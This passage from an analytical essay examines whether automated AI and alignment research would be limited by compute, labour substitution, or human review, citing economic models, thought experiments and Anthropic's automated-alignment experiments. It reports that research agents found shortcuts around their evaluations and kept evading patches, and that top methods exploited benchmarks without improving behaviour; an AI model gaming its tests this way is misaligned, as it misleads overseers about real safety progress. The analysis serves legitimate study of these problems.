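Studies that follow firms for longer tend to find a higher σ. Charles Jones suggested that this is because firms cannot make much use of a sudden supply of workers at first, but in time invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. This takes years or decades in human industries, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. An unlimited number of AIs could even do a neural network's arithmetic themselves, replacing experiment compute altogether, so fixed experiment compute would not cap progress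 in that case. This doesn't help a developer with a fixed number of chips, because the AIs doing the arithmetic would need far more chips than the experiment itself.

**Workers can get better and faster.** Economic studies measure what happens when firms hire more people of the same kind, but AI developers may instead get researchers who think faster or choose experiments better. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers compared two hypothetical workforces, one made up entirely of researchers as good as the median employee and the other of researchers as good as the top employee. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. This argument applies to better copies, but a developer that only runs more copies of the same quality is in much the same position as the firms in the economic studies.

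If researchers make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow without new hardware. This is a serious objection to holding E fixed, but it holds only if researchers can keep learning from models of a given size. If they need near-frontier experiments, better algorithms do not increase the number they can run, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful.

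Forethought responds that researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller tests. It also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This history is strong evidence against a σ of zero, at which fewer experiments would have meant slower progress however many researchers joined. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since the number of researchers grew a great deal in the same years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that some of the progress may also have depended on the growth in training runs itself. That growth would end if compute stayed fixed.

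Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and doubts that the speed-up is capped anywhere below 30-fold. With abundant labour, a company could optimise every part of its software, design much better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the bad ones early. These are real differences from manufacturing, where a washing-machine factory, for example, has nothing quite like a small-scale experiment. But both figures rest on judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low cap.

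**Only one approach has to work.** The formula assumes that research always combines labour and compute in the same way. But AI researchers could improve the software around a model, generate better training data, or rely on small experiments, and they would choose whichever approach made the best use of plentiful labour. A shortage of compute would stop them only if it held back all of these approaches. This may be the most important argument, because it explains why σ could be higher for a research field than for any single kind of project within it.

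Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will at some point raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute limits. It also holds that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That may be true of whether an explosion starts, but the choice matters sooner to a developer with a deadline. With a thousand times the labour, research speeds up 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0, so ten years of research would take a year in the first case and less than four months in the second.

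### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

Setting a to 0.5 assumes that today's AI companies happen to balance labour and compute. Consider a company with all the chips of a leading AI developer but only one employee, Bob, who is about as able as a typical researcher but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist there could also set a to 0.5 and ρ to −0.4, and would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could never make research more than six times as fast. But real AI companies are already far more than six times as fast as Bob. The same reasoning also fails when compute is scarce. For a company with thousands of researchers and a single abacus, the formula would imply that adding all the world's chips could make research at most six times as fast.

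These examples discredit the assumption about balance more than the formula. Suppose that ρ is −0.4 and that a company with 4,000 ordinary researchers is in balance. Bob supplies one 40,000th of that company's labour, so at his company an extra 1% of compute would raise progress by only 0.014%. The economist should therefore have set a to 0.014. The cap would then have been about 41,000 times Bob's speed, compared with a sixfold speed-up at the real company for the same σ.

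Today's companies resemble each of the two in some ways. They pay the best researchers very high salaries, so labour must be scarce. Their researchers also ask for more compute, which Bob would have no reason to do, since he cannot use the chips he has. An intermediate value of *a* is therefore reasonable for now, though nobody can say whether it is a third or two-thirds.

History is harder to reconcile with a low σ. According to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a guest post written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 or so years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current AI boom. Suppose labour grew a thousandfold over the same period, and labour and compute are in balance today. Then a ρ of −0.4 implies that doubling the number of researchers in AlexNet's day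 would have sped up progress by about 1.5%, which few people who worked in the field then would believe.

A defender of the low σ can again count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments has changed by far less than ten-million-fold, so the formula no longer implies that researchers were once almost worthless. Much of the dispute about compute depends on whether one counts experiments or raw compute.

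### The slow corporations

Greenblatt's thought experiment, which does not use the formula, compares three imaginary AI companies that use the same total compute, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |

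AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thought in one calendar year. Each company's hardware is assumed to finish its share of the computing in whatever time that company has, so having 50 years to run the machines gives no advantage.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its own time or less. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change, but with a larger difference in staff numbers. So anyone who thinks the loss of labour would slow research at least tenfold should expect the gain in labour to speed it up at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

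When σ is below 1 in the production formula, cutting labour slows research by more than an equivalent increase speeds it up. With ρ at −0.4 and a at 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research 26 times slower, while multiplying it by a hundred makes research only 3.9 times as fast. With the same a, the two effects are equal only when σ is 1, at tenfold each.

Greenblatt replies with another thought experiment, about aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly than we do, and whose best researchers are only as good as our average ones. Faster and better researchers would help these aliens a lot. We should expect a similar gain ourselves unless we can show that human researchers happen to be close to the limit of what better labour can achieve.

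This fairly shifts the burden of proof, but the two cases are not quite symmetrical. SlowCorp would have more than 600,000 chips per researcher during its week, so its researchers would have little reason to complain of a shortage. Human researchers do complain of one, which gives us evidence about our position that the aliens lack about theirs. SlowCorp might also do badly partly because its methods were designed for a different mix of inputs. A company that had always had a few slow researchers and many chips would have learned to automate its searches, and would probably lose less than Greenblatt supposes. SlowCorp's loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a company would gain from more and faster researchers.

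In the thought experiment, the number of copies also contributes less than their speed and quality. To allow for duplicated work, Greenblatt assumes that going from 4,000 to 200,000 staff multiplies useful labour by only 50^0.3, or about 3.2. The remaining factor of about six in his 20-fold speed-up must come from researchers who think 50 times as fast and are all world-class. A developer that could only add copies at human speed and ordinary quality would get only the 3.2-fold increase.

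### Measuring σ by experiment

Historical prices are consistent with σ anywhere from 0 to about 2.6, and thought experiments depend on people's intuitions, so direct experiments would help more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Random assignment would keep a company's habit of giving more chips to its most promising projects from distorting the result.

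Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, so the paper suggests using cheaper AI agents instead. An experimenter can also multiply agents by a hundred or a thousand, and only changes of that size separate the rows of the first table. The team comparisons described earlier do not measure σ, because they were not designed to vary labour and compute separately. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' experiment, for instance, every extra agent came with its own GPU. A suitable design would extend Trammell's test with growing teams by giving some teams a fixed number of GPUs regardless of size, and others more GPUs as they grew.

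The paper's easiest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could give a rough value for a, but would help very little in estimating σ, because doubling is too small a change. With a at 0.5, twice the labour gives a speed-up of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.40 if it is 0.83 and 1.41 if it is 1. No manager can tell 40% more progress from 41%, even though the speed-up is capped at 32 when σ is 0.83 and has no cap when σ is 1.

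Another kind of experiment would directly test whether to count raw compute or the number of near-frontier experiments. Researchers could develop many training methods on small models, then check how many still help on much larger ones. If most do, small tests can replace large ones, and raw compute is closer to the right measure. If most fail, companies need near-frontier experiments, and a fixed stock of chips will limit them sooner. The most informative test requires a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

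The same trials would work for alignment problems where progress can be scored. For example, an experimenter could have agents try to reduce sycophancy in a small model, and vary the number of agents and the number of GPUs separately. This would give the first value of σ for any part of alignment research.

### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

So far, we have ignored the chips that extra copies need. Often those same chips could run experiments instead. Tadepalli models only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. He says his model does not cover shortages of experiment compute, and he leaves the division of chips between the two uses to future work.

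A developer with a fixed stock of chips can only modestly increase its number of copies by reallocating compute. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes that a fifth of a company's compute runs its AI researchers. Such a company could run at most five times as many copies, which would leave no compute for experiments. Doubling the copies takes away a quarter of the experiment compute, and tripling them takes away half. Suppose that labour and experiment compute are equally important at the start (a is 0.5). If σ is 1, doubling or tripling the copies speeds up research by 22%, and quadrupling them gives no gain. If σ is 0.5, doubling the copies speeds up research by 9%, but tripling them slows it by 14%. The best possible split speeds up research by only 25% if σ is 1 and 11% if σ is 0.5.

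A thousandfold increase in copies must therefore come from more chips or from copies that need fewer chips each. Suppose a developer divides its chips equally between copies and experiments, again with a = 0.5, and then finds a way to run each copy on a hundredth of the chips. It can keep all the new copies or move some of their chips to experiments. If each copy needs 1/m as many chips as before, the best ratio of copy chips to experiment chips is m^(σ−1), which gives these results for m = 100.

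| σ | Best share of chips for copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 0.83 | 32% | 6.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 50 |

At a σ of 0.5, the speed-up exceeds the cap of 2 in the earlier table because the copies need less compute and the developer has moved the freed chips to experiments. The speed-up could not exceed 4, the value it would reach with unlimited labour that used no compute and every chip devoted to experiments. When σ is low, much of the benefit of more efficient copies comes from the chips they free, and the developer should use a smaller share of its compute for thinking as the copies improve. When σ is above 1, it should use a larger share.

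In principle, a company's choices could therefore reveal what it believes about σ. If the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference fell as agents became cheaper, that would be a sign that experiments were the tighter limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research, so outsiders cannot yet check for such a fall. The paper does report that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that this share had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so the growth may show only that coding agents had recently become good enough to use on a large scale.

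## How much compute alignment experiments need

Some alignment research needs no experiment compute, while some needs about a hundred chips for a week. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could therefore put many thousands of extra AI copies to work on some alignment problems but very few on others.

### From theory to frontier models

Theory costs the least because it uses compute only for the copies' own inference. Chen and colleagues report that inference for one agent costs $4 an hour, so running one copy on theory continuously for a year would cost about $35,000.

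Evaluating an existing model means running it many times without training it. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an automated auditor held 548 conversations with each new version of a model and rated ten kinds of bad behaviour from the same transcripts. Benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per version. One audit probably takes little compute compared with the training before it, but the agents submitted 568 versions, and auditing them all took about 310,000 conversations.

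Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can take very little compute or a great deal. In 2024 an Anthropic team extracted features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) from Claude 3 Sonnet. The team wrote that finding all of the model's features would take much more compute than training it did.

Fine-tuning a small model took about half an hour on one GPU in the August experiments. Training or retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more compute. No published alignment experiment seems to have used nearly as much compute as training such a model from scratch, but an AI agent at Anthropic has retrained an early version of one.

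### What thinking and testing cost

An H200, the GPU that the August agents used for small models, rents for about $4 an hour. The cheapest of 12 providers charged about $3.44 in June 2026, according to *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026). For October, *NVIDIA H200 GPU Guide 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists $3.85 on the Akash network, and *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (Jarvislabs, 2026) lists $4.59.

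At $4 an hour, training one method in August cost about $2, and the agents' inference cost between $2 and $6 per method. The upper figure comes from dividing the at most 2,400 agent-hours used by the ten teams of five agents among their 1,601 methods, which gives 1.5 hours each. The lower figure assumes that an agent waited for its own training run and so spent at least half an hour on each method. Training therefore made up between a quarter and half of the total cost. If each agent kept a GPU to itself even when it wasn't training anything, hardware and inference cost about the same. These figures leave out the machines that scored the results.

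The April experiment cost $22 per agent-hour for inference and hardware combined, and Wen and colleagues do not give the split. If inference also cost $4 an hour in that experiment, the other $18 would have rented four or five H200s per agent. If each agent had only one H200, inference would have cost $18 an hour. On these assumptions, hardware could have been anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths of the total.

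For larger models, experiments clearly cost more than inference. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents its own eight H100s for a week. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up almost 40% since October 2025. At that price, each agent's GPUs cost $18.80 an hour and its inference about $4, so experiments made up 82% of the cost. One such run would cost about $38,000 in GPUs and $8,000 in inference.

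These shares give a very rough first estimate of how much a fixed supply of chips would limit each kind of work. With σ at 0.83, a thousand times the labour on the same chips would speed up research tenfold if compute makes up half the cost, but only about twofold if it makes up 82%. The estimate assumes that the experimenters chose the most productive mix of agents and GPUs, but they may have chosen a convenient one.

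### Testing on larger models

Small experiments save compute only if their results hold on larger models. One of the April methods gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The method estimates how reliable each of the weak model's labels is, then corrects the doubtful ones using the strong model's own predictions. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but its best configuration gained only 0.5 points on Sonnet 4.

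Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge. They had it choose between two replies in a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. They did not try letting it reason first.

The method that won on the small models, with a PGR of 0.97, was not the one that failed to transfer, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the failure as the winning method's. One method's failure to transfer is weak evidence about the others. Still, Wen and colleagues warn that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

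The August methods did better, but the increase in model size was probably much smaller. For each of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues took a method that agents had found on a small model and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Every larger model improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and nearly all improved in open-ended audits. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 70 times as large.

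In the two week-long runs, agents searched directly on larger models. One team worked on GLM-4 (32 billion parameters) and the other on Qwen2.5 (72 billion). Each tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The best acceptable method closed 22% of the gap to a perfect score on GLM-4 and 39% on Qwen2.5, using a measure that penalises a method for every behaviour it fails to improve.

In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Anthropic had given the checkpoint some alignment training, but it lacked most of what the released model received. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while the published recipes for two open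 models used about 300,000 and 1.4 million.

The comparison probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because Sonnet 5 picked its solution using the same kind of audit that produced both scores, and Anthropic trained the released model to do much more than avoid these ten faults. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

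| Model under study | Agents | Time | Methods tried | Methods per agent-hour | GPU-hours available per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, one fault per team | 50 | up to 48 hours | 1,601 | at least 0.67 | about 0.5 |
| GLM-4 (32 billion) | 12 | 7 days | 341 | 0.17 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 12 | 7 days | 227 | 0.11 | 71 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | about 60 hours | over 50 | about 0.8 if one agent | not given |

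An agent working on GLM-4 or Qwen2.5 tried at most a quarter as many methods per hour as an agent working on a small model, and had roughly 100 times as many GPU-hours for each method. Model size explains only part of this difference. A small-model method had to fix one fault, and a program scored it on three to five benchmarks, whereas every version on the larger models went through the 548-conversation audit. The GLM-4 team submitted a version every 30 minutes on average. If an audit took nearly that long, the agents were waiting for the auditor, and more training chips would not have helped.

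Sonnet 5 tried a solution about every 70 minutes, assuming a single agent did all the work. This is surprisingly quick for retraining such a large model, and close to the pace on small models. To limit the compute and time each attempt took, Chen and colleagues let Sonnet 5 write training data but not invent training methods. Alignment experiments on a frontier model can therefore be quick if the developer has enough chips to retrain the model and the fault responds to a small amount of training.

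### Failures that take days to appear

Chen and colleagues worry that harder faults will be less convenient to study. Some may appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, for which Chen and colleagues think feedback is easier to get.

If a fault occurred in 1% of three-day runs, researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. For an 80% chance of detecting that a fix had halved the rate, at the 5% significance level, they would need about 4,700 runs with the fix and 4,700 without it. At $4 an hour, each run costs $288, so the comparison would cost about $2.7 million, whereas training a small-model method in August cost about $2.

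Buying enough chips would allow all 9,400 runs to go on at once, but the results would still take three days. That allows at most 60 rounds in 180 days, whereas an August agent could try a new method every hour and a half or less.

Capabilities researchers who train agents for days-long tasks also have to wait days for results, but they are usually trying to make something happen more often, and can see whether it does in a few dozen runs. Alignment researchers may be trying to confirm that something rare has become rarer, which takes many more runs.

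Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether a fix will work, much like the simulator described earlier. Agents could also learn which short tests predict the results of long ones. Using those short tests might greatly reduce the compute needed. For example, if researchers could recreate the situation in which the fault occurs on the third day, they could start each test there and skip the first two days. But they would have to know what triggers the fault, and with a new kind of fault they might not.

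### Who gets the chips

In 2023, OpenAI pledged its alignment team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more.

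Kahn's sources said the team received much less compute than the promised share, through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team still published experiments, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

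Later in 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). This time the compute was for safety measures, which can include much more than one team's research. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring may prevent serious harm, but it does not give alignment researchers compute for experiments. OpenAI also paused some frontier training that month and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

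No leading AI company seems to publish the share of its compute that goes to alignment research. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort companies' publications by title, but it counts a short theoretical note the same as a paper that required a month of training runs.

Public and charitable support is easier to see and small by comparison. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had more than £27 million by February 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). It had made 60 grants, which would average £450,000 if they had used the whole £27 million, and it offers researchers access to compute. In October Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents, according to UA.News' *Nvidia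 to provide $250m for AI safety research in Britain* (2026).

At the H100 contract price, $50 million a year rents about 2,400 GPUs. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than a million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A fifth of that would be $10 billion, or 200 times Nvidia's yearly contribution of $50 million.

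### Could alignment research use much more?

Anthropic's own experiments used very little of the company's compute. If the two runs, each a week long, took place at the same time, they occupied 192 training GPUs, less than one in 5,000 of Anthropic's probable total. It is unclear whether alignment researchers, human or AI, could do anything useful with a thousand times as many.

One reason to doubt it is that both Anthropic papers name researchers' time as the limit on alignment work today. Someone has to think of the experiments before chips can run them. AI copies would relax that limit, but the August results suggest that searching harder on the same problems soon stops producing better results. The agents found the best method for Qwen2.5 about halfway through the week, then submitted 112 more versions over 80 hours without improving on it. At contract prices, those last 80 hours cost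 about $18,000 in GPUs, as much as the whole April experiment.

More search can also improve a score without improving the model's behaviour much. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks on two of their leaderboards. For prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model, the winner improved results by 6.6 points and a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved them by 6.2. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. In another test, three teams each tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, scored on a single benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark but, on average, hardly improved on three others.

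The agents also didn't need much training data. For most of the ten faults, the methods that scored best had not used more examples than the other methods. The methods differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled test, but there is no sign here that the agents lacked compute for longer training.

Evidence also suggests that small budgets keep researchers away from promising methods. Only two of the 1,601 August methods relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good behaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of one GPU for 30 minutes. In April, ideas that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. If so, a thousand agents confined to small models would keep rejecting methods that work on more capable ones.

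Small budgets may be part of the reason for the disappointing returns at the top of the leaderboards. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot distinguish: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models and short training runs may allow no further improvement, or progress may be continuing too slowly for their test to detect. More compute would help a lot if small models and short runs are the limit. If the benchmarks are the limit, researchers need better ones, and more compute would only help agents exploit the old ones.

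Research on interpretability and rare failures could probably use almost any amount of compute, but it is less certain whether this would be worth the money. Researchers may not need to identify every feature in a model to notice that it is deceiving them, and a good short test could replace thousands of long runs.

Alignment researchers could probably make good use of far more compute than outside funders provide, mostly by moving from small models to large ones. Repeating the August search on a 72-billion-parameter model was the same kind of experiment, but it took over 100 times as many GPU-hours per method. It is harder to see how researchers would use a fifth of a leading company's chips now, because they have so few research problems where results can be scored reliably.

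How soon copies of an AI researcher would run short of chips depends on the type of work they do. A fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would give one GPU each to 340,000 agents experimenting on small models, far more agents than anyone has useful small experiments for. The same chips would give eight GPUs each to 42,500 agents working on larger models, not counting the chips needed to run the agents. Nvidia's contribution would supply about 300 agents at eight GPUs each, so university researchers with unlimited copies would run short of chips long before the companies did.

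## Research steps that still wait for people

Even if a developer has enough chips for every experiment, its AI copies may have to wait for people, who must still decide which problems to study and whether a result is good enough to act on. As the copies do everything else faster, these decisions take up a larger share of the total research time.

### Research as a collection of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large number of tasks that all contribute to one result. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth equation appeared earlier.) His formula for the rate of progress is

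dZ/dt = ζ Z^φ × [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks j]^(1/θ)

Z measures whatever the researchers want to improve, such as how long people with a heart condition live, and r(j) is the output of task j. The constant ζ only sets the scale, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

The exponent θ is negative, so the tasks complement one another. A laboratory that leaves one task undone makes no progress, however well it does the others. θ works like ρ in the formula for labour and compute, so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

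In this model, how much AI speeds up research depends on three things: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks (measured by θ).

In the simplest case, one researcher does one task after another for 100 days. If AI copies take over 90 days of that work and finish it almost instantly, the researcher still needs ten days for the rest, so the project can be at most 10 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, with the human steps as the part that cannot be divided among copies. If the copies need one day for their part, the project takes 11 days, and doubling the number of copies saves at most half a day.

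Jones's formula for the speed-up also covers cases in which the copies are good but not infinitely fast:

speed-up = [q^(−b) × s × (1 − h(1 − γ))/γ + h(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do today, and s is the share of the research budget that pays for machines. The machines become q times as productive per dollar, and people keep a share h of the tasks they do now. The table uses the values in Jones's main example (γ = 1/2, s = 1/3 and θ = −1).

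| Share of their present tasks that people keep | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| A tenth | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| A hundredth | 21 | 188 | 22,500 |

Getting a hundred times as many AI copies for the same money counts as a hundredfold rise in productivity, but if people keep all their present tasks, it only doubles the pace of research. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the machine budget also pays for things like microscopes and buildings. If AI does only half of today's machine tasks, even unlimited AI productivity speeds up research by just 44%.

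The ceiling is 225 when people keep a tenth of their tasks, compared with 10 for the single researcher, whose ten days were fixed. It is higher because a laboratory in Jones's model moves the money it saves on automated tasks to the tasks that people still do. If people did everything at the start, automating nine-tenths of the tasks puts ten times as many people on the rest, and the model assumes that those tasks then go ten times as fast. The ceiling is then 10 × 10 = 100. His example laboratory also moves the third of its budget that used to pay for machines to the remaining human tasks, which raises the ceiling to 225.

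Alignment research probably could not get this second gain. Ten people cannot read one paper ten times as fast as one person. If they judge ten separate projects instead, the laboratory finishes ten times as many projects as it did before automation, which brings the ceiling back to 10. Staff who used to write code may also be poor judges of whether an experiment provides evidence about honesty.

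The value of θ matters too. Jones cites his earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study varied the people on research teams, not the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate.

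### The human steps in alignment research

In the April experiment, people chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring method, and nine agents did the rest. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can keep improving on without merely fitting the test.

A good automatic evaluation lets people check only the best-scoring methods instead of every one. The August agents needed at most an hour and a half per method, so one agent running 24 hours a day produced at least 16 methods. At half an hour each, checking them all would take a person at least eight hours. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, though they expect the ideas to become harder to verify if developers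 reward agents only for results.

But the evaluations can run out. Suppose ten people each build one good evaluation a month. The August teams spent at most 240 agent-hours on each fault. At that rate, 120 evaluations a year supply 28,800 agent-hours of work, enough to keep just over three copies running all year. The week-long runs with 12 agents used 2,016 agent-hours each, and 120 evaluations of that length would occupy about 28 copies for the year. The figure of one evaluation per person per month is a guess, and agents could do some of the building, but a developer with thousands of copies would need far more evaluations, or much harder ones.

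Evaluations also need repairs. The April agents found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could label answers without learning anything about supervision. The researchers patched the environment, and the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours. Every patch takes human time, and a thousand agents would probably find more gaps than nine did.

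*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the August paper, notes that people also have to revise benchmarks for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. The agents gained nothing from starting with human ideas about how to fix a fault, but people had chosen all ten faults, which were "well-characterized" in that other researchers had already described them and built ways to measure them.

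When nobody has yet described a fault, researchers first have to turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide which questions matter. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) considers this the main bottleneck. He thinks AI can suggest ways to make a worry precise, but people still have to judge whether a suggestion captures the right worry, and this is unlikely to change within 18 months. This is one researcher's forecast, but it agrees with how the work was divided in both Anthropic experiments.

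The last human step is approving a method for a production model. Wen and colleagues note that a developer has to consider things a single score leaves out, such as whether the method uses hardware efficiently and fits the company's existing systems. The developer also has to decide whether the resulting model is safe enough to release. In the early stages of automation that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes, people make this decision by combining evidence from many experiments, possibly through something as informal as a survey of the research staff.

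### Intelligence or institutions

Some forecasts assume that better AI will take care of these steps. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* calls this the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research. In this version, AI capability limits the research, so a developer could leave most of the work until the critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on institutional capacity, which somebody has to build.

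According to Kahn, for example, managers refused OpenAI's Superalignment team the GPUs it asked for. A more capable research agent would not have gotten the team those GPUs, and it might have made the shortage worse by producing more experiments to run.

Yet intelligence was clearly the bottleneck until recently. No institution, however well organised, could have run the April experiment with 2023 models. More capable agents may also take over some of what now looks like institutional work. For instance, they could draft evaluations or prepare the evidence a review committee needs, so that it can decide in a day instead of a month.

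The paper's argument is therefore stronger against adding copies than against improving them. If people do a task because one copy does it badly or because nobody trusts a copy to do it, a thousand more copies of the same quality cannot take it over, though a better copy might.

Even if the paper understates how much capability matters, developers still need time to hire and train people to design evaluations. If this takes three months and a developer starts only when the critical period begins, half of a six-month period will have passed before the new staff start work.

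### More results without more knowledge

Even if people keep up with the copies' output, a large body of research can contain barely more knowledge than a small one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but much weaker if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave.

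Suppose that a safe system always passes a study and an unsafe one has a 10% chance of passing. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system has a one in ten billion chance of passing ten of them. But if there is a 5% chance that all the studies share a false assumption that lets every unsafe system pass, its chance of passing them all is 14.5% with one study, about 6% with two, and 5% with ten or a thousand. After the second study, further studies that rely on the same assumption barely lower this chance, and getting it below 5% requires a study that does not rely on it.

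Copies of one model make this more likely because they share blind spots. Human researchers share biases too, but some of them learned different methods and distrust each other's assumptions. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, so that people have fewer dependencies to trace, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

A larger volume of results also puts pressure on reviewers. Suppose copies produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are sound. Careful reviewers accept all the sound ones and 5% of the rest, so 31% of the accepted results are flawed. Then the copies produce 10,000 results, of which 1,000 are sound, and the same reviewers have to hurry. If they still accept all the sound results but now accept 20% of the flawed ones, the laboratory has ten times as many sound results, but 64% of the results it accepts are flawed.

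In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. The AI Security Institute's researchers argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because the release of a dangerous system may be what exposes the mistake.

One proposed way to save human reading time is for agents to periodically write a few new pieces of research meant to carry the main lessons of a large body of work. People could read these instead of the thousands of original papers. To score the pieces, a separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. Nobody seems to have tested this yet, and a good summary of mistaken papers would pass on their mistakes.

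### What happened when programmers produced more

The best measurements of AI producing work faster than people can review it come from software, where AI tools have been in wide use for longest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

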